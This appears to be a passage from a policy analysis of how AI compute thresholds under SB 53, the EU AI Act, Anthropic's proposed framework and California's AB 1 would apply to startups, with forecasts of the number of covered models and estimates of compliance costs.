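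Being ahead doesn't always help with defense, though. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For an ability like that, the startup's two-year lag makes little difference to the public. Some dangerous abilities may not need much compute either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

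The gap between the leaders and other developers can also close if the leaders reach a performance ceiling, because the access effect continues and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them achieves almost nothing. If AI progress stalled in this way, small developers would start to match the leaders, and a moving capability test like the EU's would begin to include them even though the technology had stopped producing new dangers.

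### Whether small developers get the full gain

In the example, the startup benefits from new methods as much as the laboratory does, but in practice some methods help only in large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than 100-fold by testing the main innovations on small models and using estimates from other research for the ones they hadn't tested. Much of the difference came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers that language models use now. The advantage of transformers is modest in small training runs but becomes huge as compute increases.

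Over 11 years, 22,000-fold is about 2.5-fold a year and 100-fold is about 1.5-fold. The lower rate may not apply to a startup, since the models in these experiments were far smaller than anything a company would sell. But the formula C0 / g^t uses the same g at every scale, and this result suggests that g varies with scale. Ho and colleagues also assume the same rate at every scale in their sixfold estimate. They say that requirements may fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to check.

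Suppose g is 3 until the required compute falls to 10^25 FLOP, and 1.5 below that. The startup with $5 million would reach the ability after 2.3 years instead of 2.2, while the university group with $500,000 would wait nearly six years instead of about four. If gains shrink at smaller scales, a fixed capability test would therefore take longer to cover academics and volunteers than the simple formula predicts, but it would cover well-funded startups about as soon.

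Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how the same effect can inflate the rates that companies measure internally. Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research without more chips, and he uses invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports that efficiency has roughly tripled. But part of that gain appears only because the second run was larger. If the company used its 2026 methods on a run of 10^25 FLOP, the gain might be 2.5-fold.

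Davidson thinks the difference is small when companies measure progress every few months. It could be larger for a startup, whose training runs may be a tenth or a hundredth the size of a leading company's. He guesses that rumors of "10x/year efficiency gains" come from the first kind of calculation, so lawmakers should be careful about applying that figure to small developers.

Small developers also need to know about the new methods. Heim and Pilz note that leading companies may keep their improvements secret, which would widen their lead. Barnett's evidence suggests that many become public anyway. He cataloged 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had needed. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways to do mathematically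 identical calculations.

A university group can therefore discover a method that makes everyone's training cheaper, and limits on compute wouldn't do much to stop this. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and worries about where such progress leads, sees that as a problem for governing AI through compute. His sample includes only methods that developers of open models have described, which is an important gap. It also leaves out failed experiments and later checks that a method still works in a large run. The compute researchers use for these experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so small groups may contribute less in future.

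### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credited fast algorithmic progress and said that public estimates of the models' compute had usually been too high. Many used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

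Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified on X that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN also reported. One proposed fix for compute thresholds is to count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, but most of these models would still fall below 10^26 even if all of the developer's own training were counted.

The disclosure weakens one of the main arguments for a line at that level. A regulator who chose 10^26 in 2024 would have expected the next generation of models to cross it. Two years later, some models with new abilities used less training compute than that. Transformer's reply to Hooker, that new dangers appear first in the models with the most training compute, can still be right about the very largest models, but a line at 10^26 would miss some of the models that advance the frontier.

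Anthropic probably remains covered in California. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, pointed out that "most" means the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. Under SB 53, one model above the line makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But the law's safety framework duties apply only to models above the line, so they wouldn't cover most of the Claude models that people used in 2026. A company that kept every model below 10^26 would fall outside the law entirely, whatever its revenue.

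For startups, a 10^26 FLOP line looks even more lenient than before. At the prices in the example, a company that raised $90 million for one run could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than many of the 2026 Claude models used, and have no duties under the state laws. Its model might not be nearly as good, because Anthropic's unpublished methods are part of the reason its models need so little compute. As those methods spread or other developers find their own, more companies will be able to train comparable models below the line.

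Nesov tried to estimate how close that point is. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer using those methods could match it with about 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but they show that a little progress can move a model from well above the line to right at it. At g = 6, a threefold gain in efficiency would take a little over seven months.

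The EU's 10^25 FLOP line is less affected, because a model could use considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and still be several times over 10^25. Anthropic's statement doesn't show how many of its models are that far over the EU's line.

A company with a small training run isn't necessarily small. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $100 million training run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for work such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models, none of which counts toward a single model's total. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A test based on a developer's total spending would include its research budget,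 and would still exempt the $5 million startup after it matched last year's Claude.

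## Who would be caught if the line fell to 10^25

A legislature that wants to cover the many Claude models below 10^26 FLOP can lower the line. Anthropic (2026) proposed a line of 10^25 FLOP in June 2026, months before it disclosed how little compute those models took. The proposal was part of its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. By December, a California bill used the same figure, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had attacked it as a burden on smaller developers.

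Both proposals combine the compute threshold with a test of the developer's finances. The details of that test matter more to startups than the tenfold drop in the threshold.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's framework imposes duties only on developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test covers well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

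Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also publish a safety framework, issue a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator.

Everyone else would have no duties, because Anthropic's framework has nothing like SB 53's lighter tier. A startup with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to publish a short report in California today, but would have no duties under the framework. The framework is therefore more lenient than SB 53 for small companies, even though its compute threshold is ten times lower.

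In mid-October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the draft "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework. The draft would override some state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

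Safety advocates thought this was far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won out. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. These critics were mainly worried about the power to stop a dangerous model, while Sacks objected to the number of companies the bill would cover.

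### Sacks's objection

Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", as 24/7 Wall St. reported, but that the bill would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he said the 10^25 line was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that rules at that level would raise costs for developers of much less capable systems, and that the best-funded laboratories could absorb those costs most easily.

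The falling price of compute supports him. If it keeps falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost less than $1 million by the end of 2030, down from about $3 million now. A startup could then cross the line with part of its first funding round. If the law had only a compute condition, it would eventually cover a large share of the companies that train their own models.

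His hundredfold figure is harder to confirm because the leading laboratories rarely publish training totals. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data set above 10^26 FLOP, and assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If the largest run was 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, that growth rate would put it at about 1.5 × 10^27 by the time Sacks spoke, so 10^27 is plausible for the very largest runs.

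The Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 FLOP used less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25, and may fall below it. Even Anthropic's largest models would have used only 30 times the threshold, if the guess of 3 × 10^26 in the discussion of backslashN's post is right.

Sacks's argument, as both outlets report it, also leaves out the company test. Under the framework, a startup that spends $3 million on a training run would have no duties until it also passed one of the financial thresholds.

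### Whether the company test could reach startups

The framework adjusts the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. At 3% inflation, it would be about $670 million after ten years. The $1 billion spending threshold is not adjusted, so over the same period it would fall to about $740 million in today's money, which is still too high to bring in a small company.

AI revenue can grow much faster than prices, though. A startup that earns $20 million from AI and triples its revenue every year would reach $540 million after three years. By then it would no longer be a small developer, but might still be young and have little experience of regulation.

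Sacks's prediction could come closer to the truth for established software companies. The framework doesn't define revenue derived from AI, so once most software has AI built in, a company with $2 billion in sales might have to count much of that money. If it could also train a 10^25 model for $1 million, it might do so to save on fees to outside AI companies. Many of Silicon Valley's larger firms could then face duties written for a handful of laboratories, while most of its startups remained exempt.

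The thresholds could also change. Anthropic wants a government agency to review them at least once a year, with input from industry and others. It also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train. That change would matter much more to startups than inflation, because a capability test without a financial condition could cover a $1 million model, as the early drafts of SB 1047 would have done.

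The draft bill would work the same way if it follows the framework's definitions, as the spokesperson's statement suggests. A startup has good reason to check whether the revised text requires a developer to meet both conditions, and who can change them.

### The case for the lower line

The best evidence for Anthropic's side is that SB 53's safety framework duties don't apply to most of the company's 2026 models. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would extend those duties to any of the models trained with more, and the financial thresholds would keep the change from affecting small companies.

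Lowering the line to 10^25 would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Suppose Anthropic released four models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a competitor released four at 5 × 10^26. The lower line would add all of Anthropic's models and none of the competitor's, which would already be covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was asking for rules that would apply to its own business. But Anthropic already publishes safety reports voluntarily, so it might have less extra work to do than a competitor starting from nothing.

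Anthropic has other interests in the outcome. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, is dated October 26, ten days after the draft became public. A single federal law could give investors more certainty than a growing number of state laws. But Anthropic's framework says Congress should override state law only if it passes a law at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals.

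Sacks has interests too, since he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and investors in young companies benefit if those companies avoid regulatory costs. He also doubts that the danger justifies much new regulation, and told CBS that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Product liability has no compute threshold, so a startup of any size could face a claim if its product hurt someone.

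Some risky models would also fall below a 10^25 threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) used DeepSeek to show the limits of SB 53's threshold, because US government tests had found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Those models were built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would have to drop by another factor of about three to cover them.

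### California's report and AB 1

California was meanwhile reconsidering its own rules. On November 18, the state's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom had ordered and four outside experts had advised on. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

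Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include a two-person startup. The recommendations listed in the summary contain no compute or revenue threshold, so the legislature had to decide which companies the standards should cover.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7. Mowshowitz says the bill would amend SB 53, lower its compute line to 10^25 FLOP, and carry out the report's recommendations, in some places going further. She introduced it less than a month before the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions were due.

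AB 1 keeps two tiers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that some requirements apply to every frontier developer, but the strongest apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These large developers would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. The bill would also require developers to assess the risks of frontier models before using them internally or releasing them, and to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

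The table compares the three coverage rules. It assumes that each developer spends only on frontier AI research, and that its revenue is below $500 million unless otherwise stated.

| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup spending $20 million a year, model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Duties of all frontier developers |
| Startup spending $150 million a year, model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Strongest duties |
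| Startup spending $80 million a year, model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter duties | No duties | Duties of all frontier developers |
| Company with $600 million in AI revenue, spending $300 million a year, model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Full duties | Strongest duties |
| Laboratory with no revenue, spending $1.5 billion a year, model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter duties | Full duties | Strongest duties |
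| Open-weight startup, largest model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No duties | No duties | No duties |

Sacks's objection fits AB 1 much better than it fits Anthropic's framework. The first startup in the table would become a frontier developer after a training run that might cost $6 million. The second would face the strongest duties before it had many customers, because the bill bases them on spending rather than revenue. One of Appenzeller's well-funded small teams could be in the same tier as Google if it spent more than $100 million within a year.

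Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, if the legislature fixes some technical problems, and says its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. That description fits the upper tier if few other companies spend $100 million a year on this research. The bill's supporters could protect startups better by indexing the $100 million figure or adding a small financial threshold to the lower tier.

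Congress could also prevent AB 1 from taking effect. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it when AB 1 appeared.

### Forecasts of covered models

Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. To forecast the numbers for 2028, they first projected how much compute the world would use for AI. They used growth estimates from two sources, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the lower one three times as much weight to get a middle estimate of about 4.1-fold.

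They then assumed that in 2025 and 2026 developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for public release, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other work. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different scales, based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of training compute, and those between 10 and 100 times smaller took about 9%.

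Epoch AI instead first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release each year and how their compute would compare with the largest run's. Its low figure comes from a scenario in which investment levels off, and its high figure from one in which investment booms. Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90% confidence interval.

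| Forecast | Line | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's middle estimate grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 118 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But the forecasts aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

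Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 in April 2025 would have raised the number of models covered from two to about 30. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning's middle estimates suggest that the same change would only double the number, from 81 to 165. Even if no one lowers it, a 10^26 line that seems safely high in 2026 will cover many models within a few years.

These numbers could be too low or too high. The database includes a model only if it is widely cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important, so it misses some smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but classed only 156 as notable. The database also counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model, though they might count as two under a law. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning include models that their developers might never offer in Europe or America.

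Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the counts above 10^26 may be too high. Both forecasts assume that past trends in training compute continue, and a tally based on outside estimates could include Claude models that did not exceed 10^26.

The forecasts also count models rather than developers. A developer that releases five models a year would account for 15 of the total after three years. The number of developers above 10^25 FLOP is therefore much smaller than 165.

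### The developers above 10^25

The table lists developers for which the company or outside researchers have published a usable figure for training compute. Most of the models are old because laboratories have become more secretive about training.

| Developer | Model | Training compute | Open weights? | Type of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Large company |
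| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Large company |
| xAI | Grok-3 | Over 10^26 FLOP | No | Large company |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Large company |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Large company |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with limits on commercial use | Startup |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | About 10^25 FLOP | No | Startup |

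Anthropic belongs with the large companies, although it has published only an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. The Nvidia figure comes from applying the usual formula to 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. The Mistral figure is an outside estimate.

Mistral and Inflection, the two startups, had far more money than most. Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros in a single round in 2025, and Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023. No university group or volunteer project appears in the table. Two of the three open-weight developers are among the world's richest companies.

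Several startups that release open-weight models are not far below the line, including Moonshot AI with Kimi K2 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), the American company Arcee AI with Trinity Large (1.3 × 10^24) and the Korean company Upstage with Solar Open 2 (9 × 10^23). If these companies increased their training compute as fast as Epoch AI expects the largest training run to grow, Moonshot would cross 10^25 in less than ten months and Upstage in about 19. If their budgets stayed the same and only chips got cheaper, Moonshot would need nearly four years and Upstage more than seven.

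Sacks's "eventually" could therefore mean 2027 or the 2030s for these companies, depending on how much money they raise. Anthropic's framework would not apply to them after they crossed the line until they also had large revenues or research budgets. AB 1 would impose duties as soon as they crossed it, if people in California could use their models.

### Tying the line to the largest training run

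Kumar and Manning also tested a line that moves with the largest training run so far. If a law covered any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, their middle forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth.

Each tenfold band of training compute contains about the same number of models because of how developers divide their compute. Kumar and Manning found that developers use roughly ten times as much compute in total on each band as on the band below it, and each model in the higher band also needs ten times as much.

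Suppose every band has 15 new models a year and the largest run grows 4.6-fold annually from 10^26 FLOP. In the first year, one band lies between a fixed 10^25 line and the largest run. By the fourth year, almost three bands do.

| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^25 FLOP since year 1 | New models above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 15 | 15 |
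| 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 35 | 75 | 15 |
| 4 | 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 45 | 120 | 15 |

The moving line always covers one band, however large the biggest training run becomes. A startup's model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the line in the first year, but a similar model trained in the second year would be below it because the line would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

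The count would depend on how concentrated compute was among developers. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030, but its other scenarios have 3 and 56. A line that moved with the largest run would also stop covering older capabilities that were still dangerous, as would the EU's moving capability test.

Startups would have trouble finding out where the line was. If Sacks is right that the largest runs use 10^27 FLOP, a line set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26, SB 53's current threshold. If the largest run used 3 × 10^26, the line would be 3 × 10^25. A founder planning a run of 5 × 10^25 would be exempt in the first case and covered in the second, and only the leading laboratories know which is correct. Those laboratories would have to report their training compute to a regulator, which could then publish the line before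 each year began.

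## What compliance costs a small developer

A founder whose model exceeds the threshold has to do extra compliance work. Under SB 53's lower tier, that might take a few days per model. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk require specialists in weapons, cyberattacks and computer security, whom a small company would probably have to hire.

### What each law requires

SB 53's lower tier covers developers above the compute threshold with $500 million or less in revenue. With each new model, they must publish the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a model card, the descriptive document developers normally publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information.

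These developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

Large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do if they find them, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. The law mostly lets each company choose its own tests and precautions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes this as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report treats how detailed a framework must be as an open question, so lawyers can't give a firm price for compliance.

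The EU is more demanding. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains in detail how to do this. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show some other way that it complies with Article 55. CSIS points out that developers also have to consider more kinds of harm than in California, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

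| Duty | SB 53, lower tier | SB 53, large developers | EU systemic-risk rules and code | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish and follow one, review it yearly, explain changes within 30 days | Write one, follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office | Mostly fixed |
| Model report | Seven basic facts | Also summarize risk assessments and any role of outside evaluators | Detailed report to the AI Office | Number of models |
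| Evaluations | None | Those the company's framework promises | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Fixed cost to design tests, then a cost per model |
| Security | None | Describe and follow its own practices | Adequate protection for model and hardware | Fixed base, then staff and sites |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Fixed readiness, then number of incidents |
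| Staff who report dangers | No retaliation, clear notice of rights | Also an anonymous reporting channel | Protection under EU whistleblower law | Mostly fixed |
| Maximum fine | None under SB 53's penalty clause | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Severity, and turnover in the EU |

The penalties differ between the tiers even more than the duties do. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a lower-tier startup that did not publish its seven facts would not be fined under that clause. An employee punished by the startup for reporting a danger could still sue, and the startup might have to pay the employee's legal fees.

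For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a startup with €10 million in turnover, 3% is €300,000, so it could in theory be fined €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose one anywhere near that large, but an investor's lawyer will still notice the maximum.

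California business groups complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. An earlier version of the bill had set the maximum fine at $10 million, and the fine doesn't apply to startups. The groups' letter, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also objected that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The law mostly addresses this objection by letting developers amend a report later.

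SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offense and 30% for later ones. A law that covered models that are cheap to train could cap fines the same way to keep them proportionate. For a $5 million training run, the maximum fine for a first offense would be $500,000.

### Why a fixed cost hits a startup harder

Writing a safety framework or designing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes about as much work for a company of 20 people as for one of 20,000. Other costs grow with the company. A developer that releases ten models a year writes ten reports, and one with a hundred million users will have more incidents to investigate than one with few users.

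Suppose the fixed part of compliance costs $1 million a year. That is 20% of a $5 million training budget and 1% of a $100 million one. The $1 million is a round number for illustration, and SB 53's lower tier should cost far less.

The loss can also be measured in time. In the earlier example with g = 3, the cost of training a model with a given ability fell 3.9-fold a year. If the startup has to take the $1 million out of its training budget, it has $4 million left and must wait two more months to afford the same model. The laboratory with $100 million waits less than three days.

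A $5 million startup is a somewhat misleading example, though, because it couldn't afford to train a model above SB 53's compute threshold. The next table therefore uses the smallest developer each rule could cover, based on the late-2026 prices implied by Heim and Koessler's figures.

| Rule | Smallest developer it could cover | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EU line at 10^25 FLOP | Startup with a $3 million training run | 33% of the run |
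| SB 53, lower tier | Startup with a $30 million training run | 3% of the run |
| SB 53, large developers | Company with just over $500 million in revenue | 0.2% of revenue |
| AB 1, strongest duties | Company spending just over $100 million a year on frontier research | 1% of that spending |

The fixed-cost argument is therefore strong against the EU's rules but weak against SB 53, which requires expensive work only from companies that can easily pay for it and very little from startups that might struggle.

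Recital 109 of the EU AI Act says that small firms should have simplified ways to comply, without excessive cost. Simplified procedures help with paperwork, but a test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is hard to simplify.

SB 53 could also benefit small developers. If the legislature funds the work, the law requires a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. A startup or university group could gain more from cheap computing than it would spend on disclosing the seven facts. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, and the state would still have to build the cluster.

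### What evaluators inside the company would add

AB 1 would send state-assigned evaluators to work inside the largest developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan does not estimate the cost or specify in its summary who would pay the evaluators. Even if the state did, developers would still have to pay engineers to answer questions, set up secure access and prepare models for testing.

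Part of this cost is fixed. Two evaluators might need one full-time employee to work with them, whether the company has 60 staff or 6,000. That employee would be a minor expense for a company just over the $100 million spending threshold, but it could be a bigger loss if the work took up the time of the few engineers who understand the model.

A yearly audit would probably interrupt a company less, because auditors are there only temporarily. An earlier version of SB 53 required one from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement for large developers. The EU's code of practice asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot to a startup, because the leading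 laboratories may have hired or booked most of the specialists.

AB 1 would also require faster reporting from small developers, who would have one hour to alert the authorities when lives are at imminent risk. Staffing a desk around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, since a week has 168 hours. A startup would more likely give two founders an emergency phone, which costs almost nothing but may not be reliable enough.

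The bill would also let the state issue emergency orders to contain an incident. If such an order took a model offline, a startup could lose its only source of income, whereas Google would still have many other products.

Mowshowitz lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the bill. Their support is some evidence that a large laboratory could comply with it, but not that a startup spending $20 million a year could comply with the parts that apply to it.

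### Nobody has a good estimate

Legislative analyses of SB 53 estimate the government's costs but not developers' costs. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. The department based this estimate on the positions it thought it would need. The bill later changed, and some of the work moved to another agency.

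That figure works out to $250,000 per position, including the consultants. At that rate, the $1 million in the example would pay for four safety staff at a startup. It might pay for only two, because many AI specialists earn much more than a state attorney.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated costs for businesses, but for a different set of rules, those covering "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system costing €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total. The Commission listed the tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied by a wage.

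Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, so the assessment doesn't include their cost. There is no good reason to expect its percentages, which would give $250,000 to $450,000 for a $5 million model, to apply to these rules. The Commission's list of tasks doesn't include testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example.

A supporting study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated the fixed costs of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own work, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Creating a safety framework is similar work. Setup alone would take 4% to 7% of a startup's €5 million budget. But companies that already have such a system would pay much less, and the estimate leaves out specialist testing, which is probably most of the cost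 for an advanced model.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that compliance takes money away from building products, which will make the market more concentrated. They give no figure for the cost of any particular duty. None of these laws would require startups to "hire thousands of lawyers," as they warn. Their underlying argument about fixed costs is sound, but nobody has collected the numbers needed to show how large the effect is.

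Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the extra cost for them is low. A startup that has never written a safety framework would face a higher extra cost if it had to write one, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the same general approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

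### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Because there is so little direct evidence, people often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Two studies found that it had large effects on small companies.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the market to compare the long run with and without the GDPR, they also estimate that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

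The drop in new apps is more worrying than the loss of existing ones. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when half as many people try, some future successes are lost. The same could happen in AI if a law discouraged small teams from training models at all. The loss of existing apps is weaker evidence of harm, because many had few users and some developers may have taken the chance to remove apps they had stopped maintaining.

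In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the US, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. If both declines apply together, total investment would be about half of what it would otherwise have been.

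The comparison with the US accounts for anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide change in investors' mood, but not for events that affected only one. The working paper also covers only the first months after May 2018, so some of the missing deals may only have been delayed.

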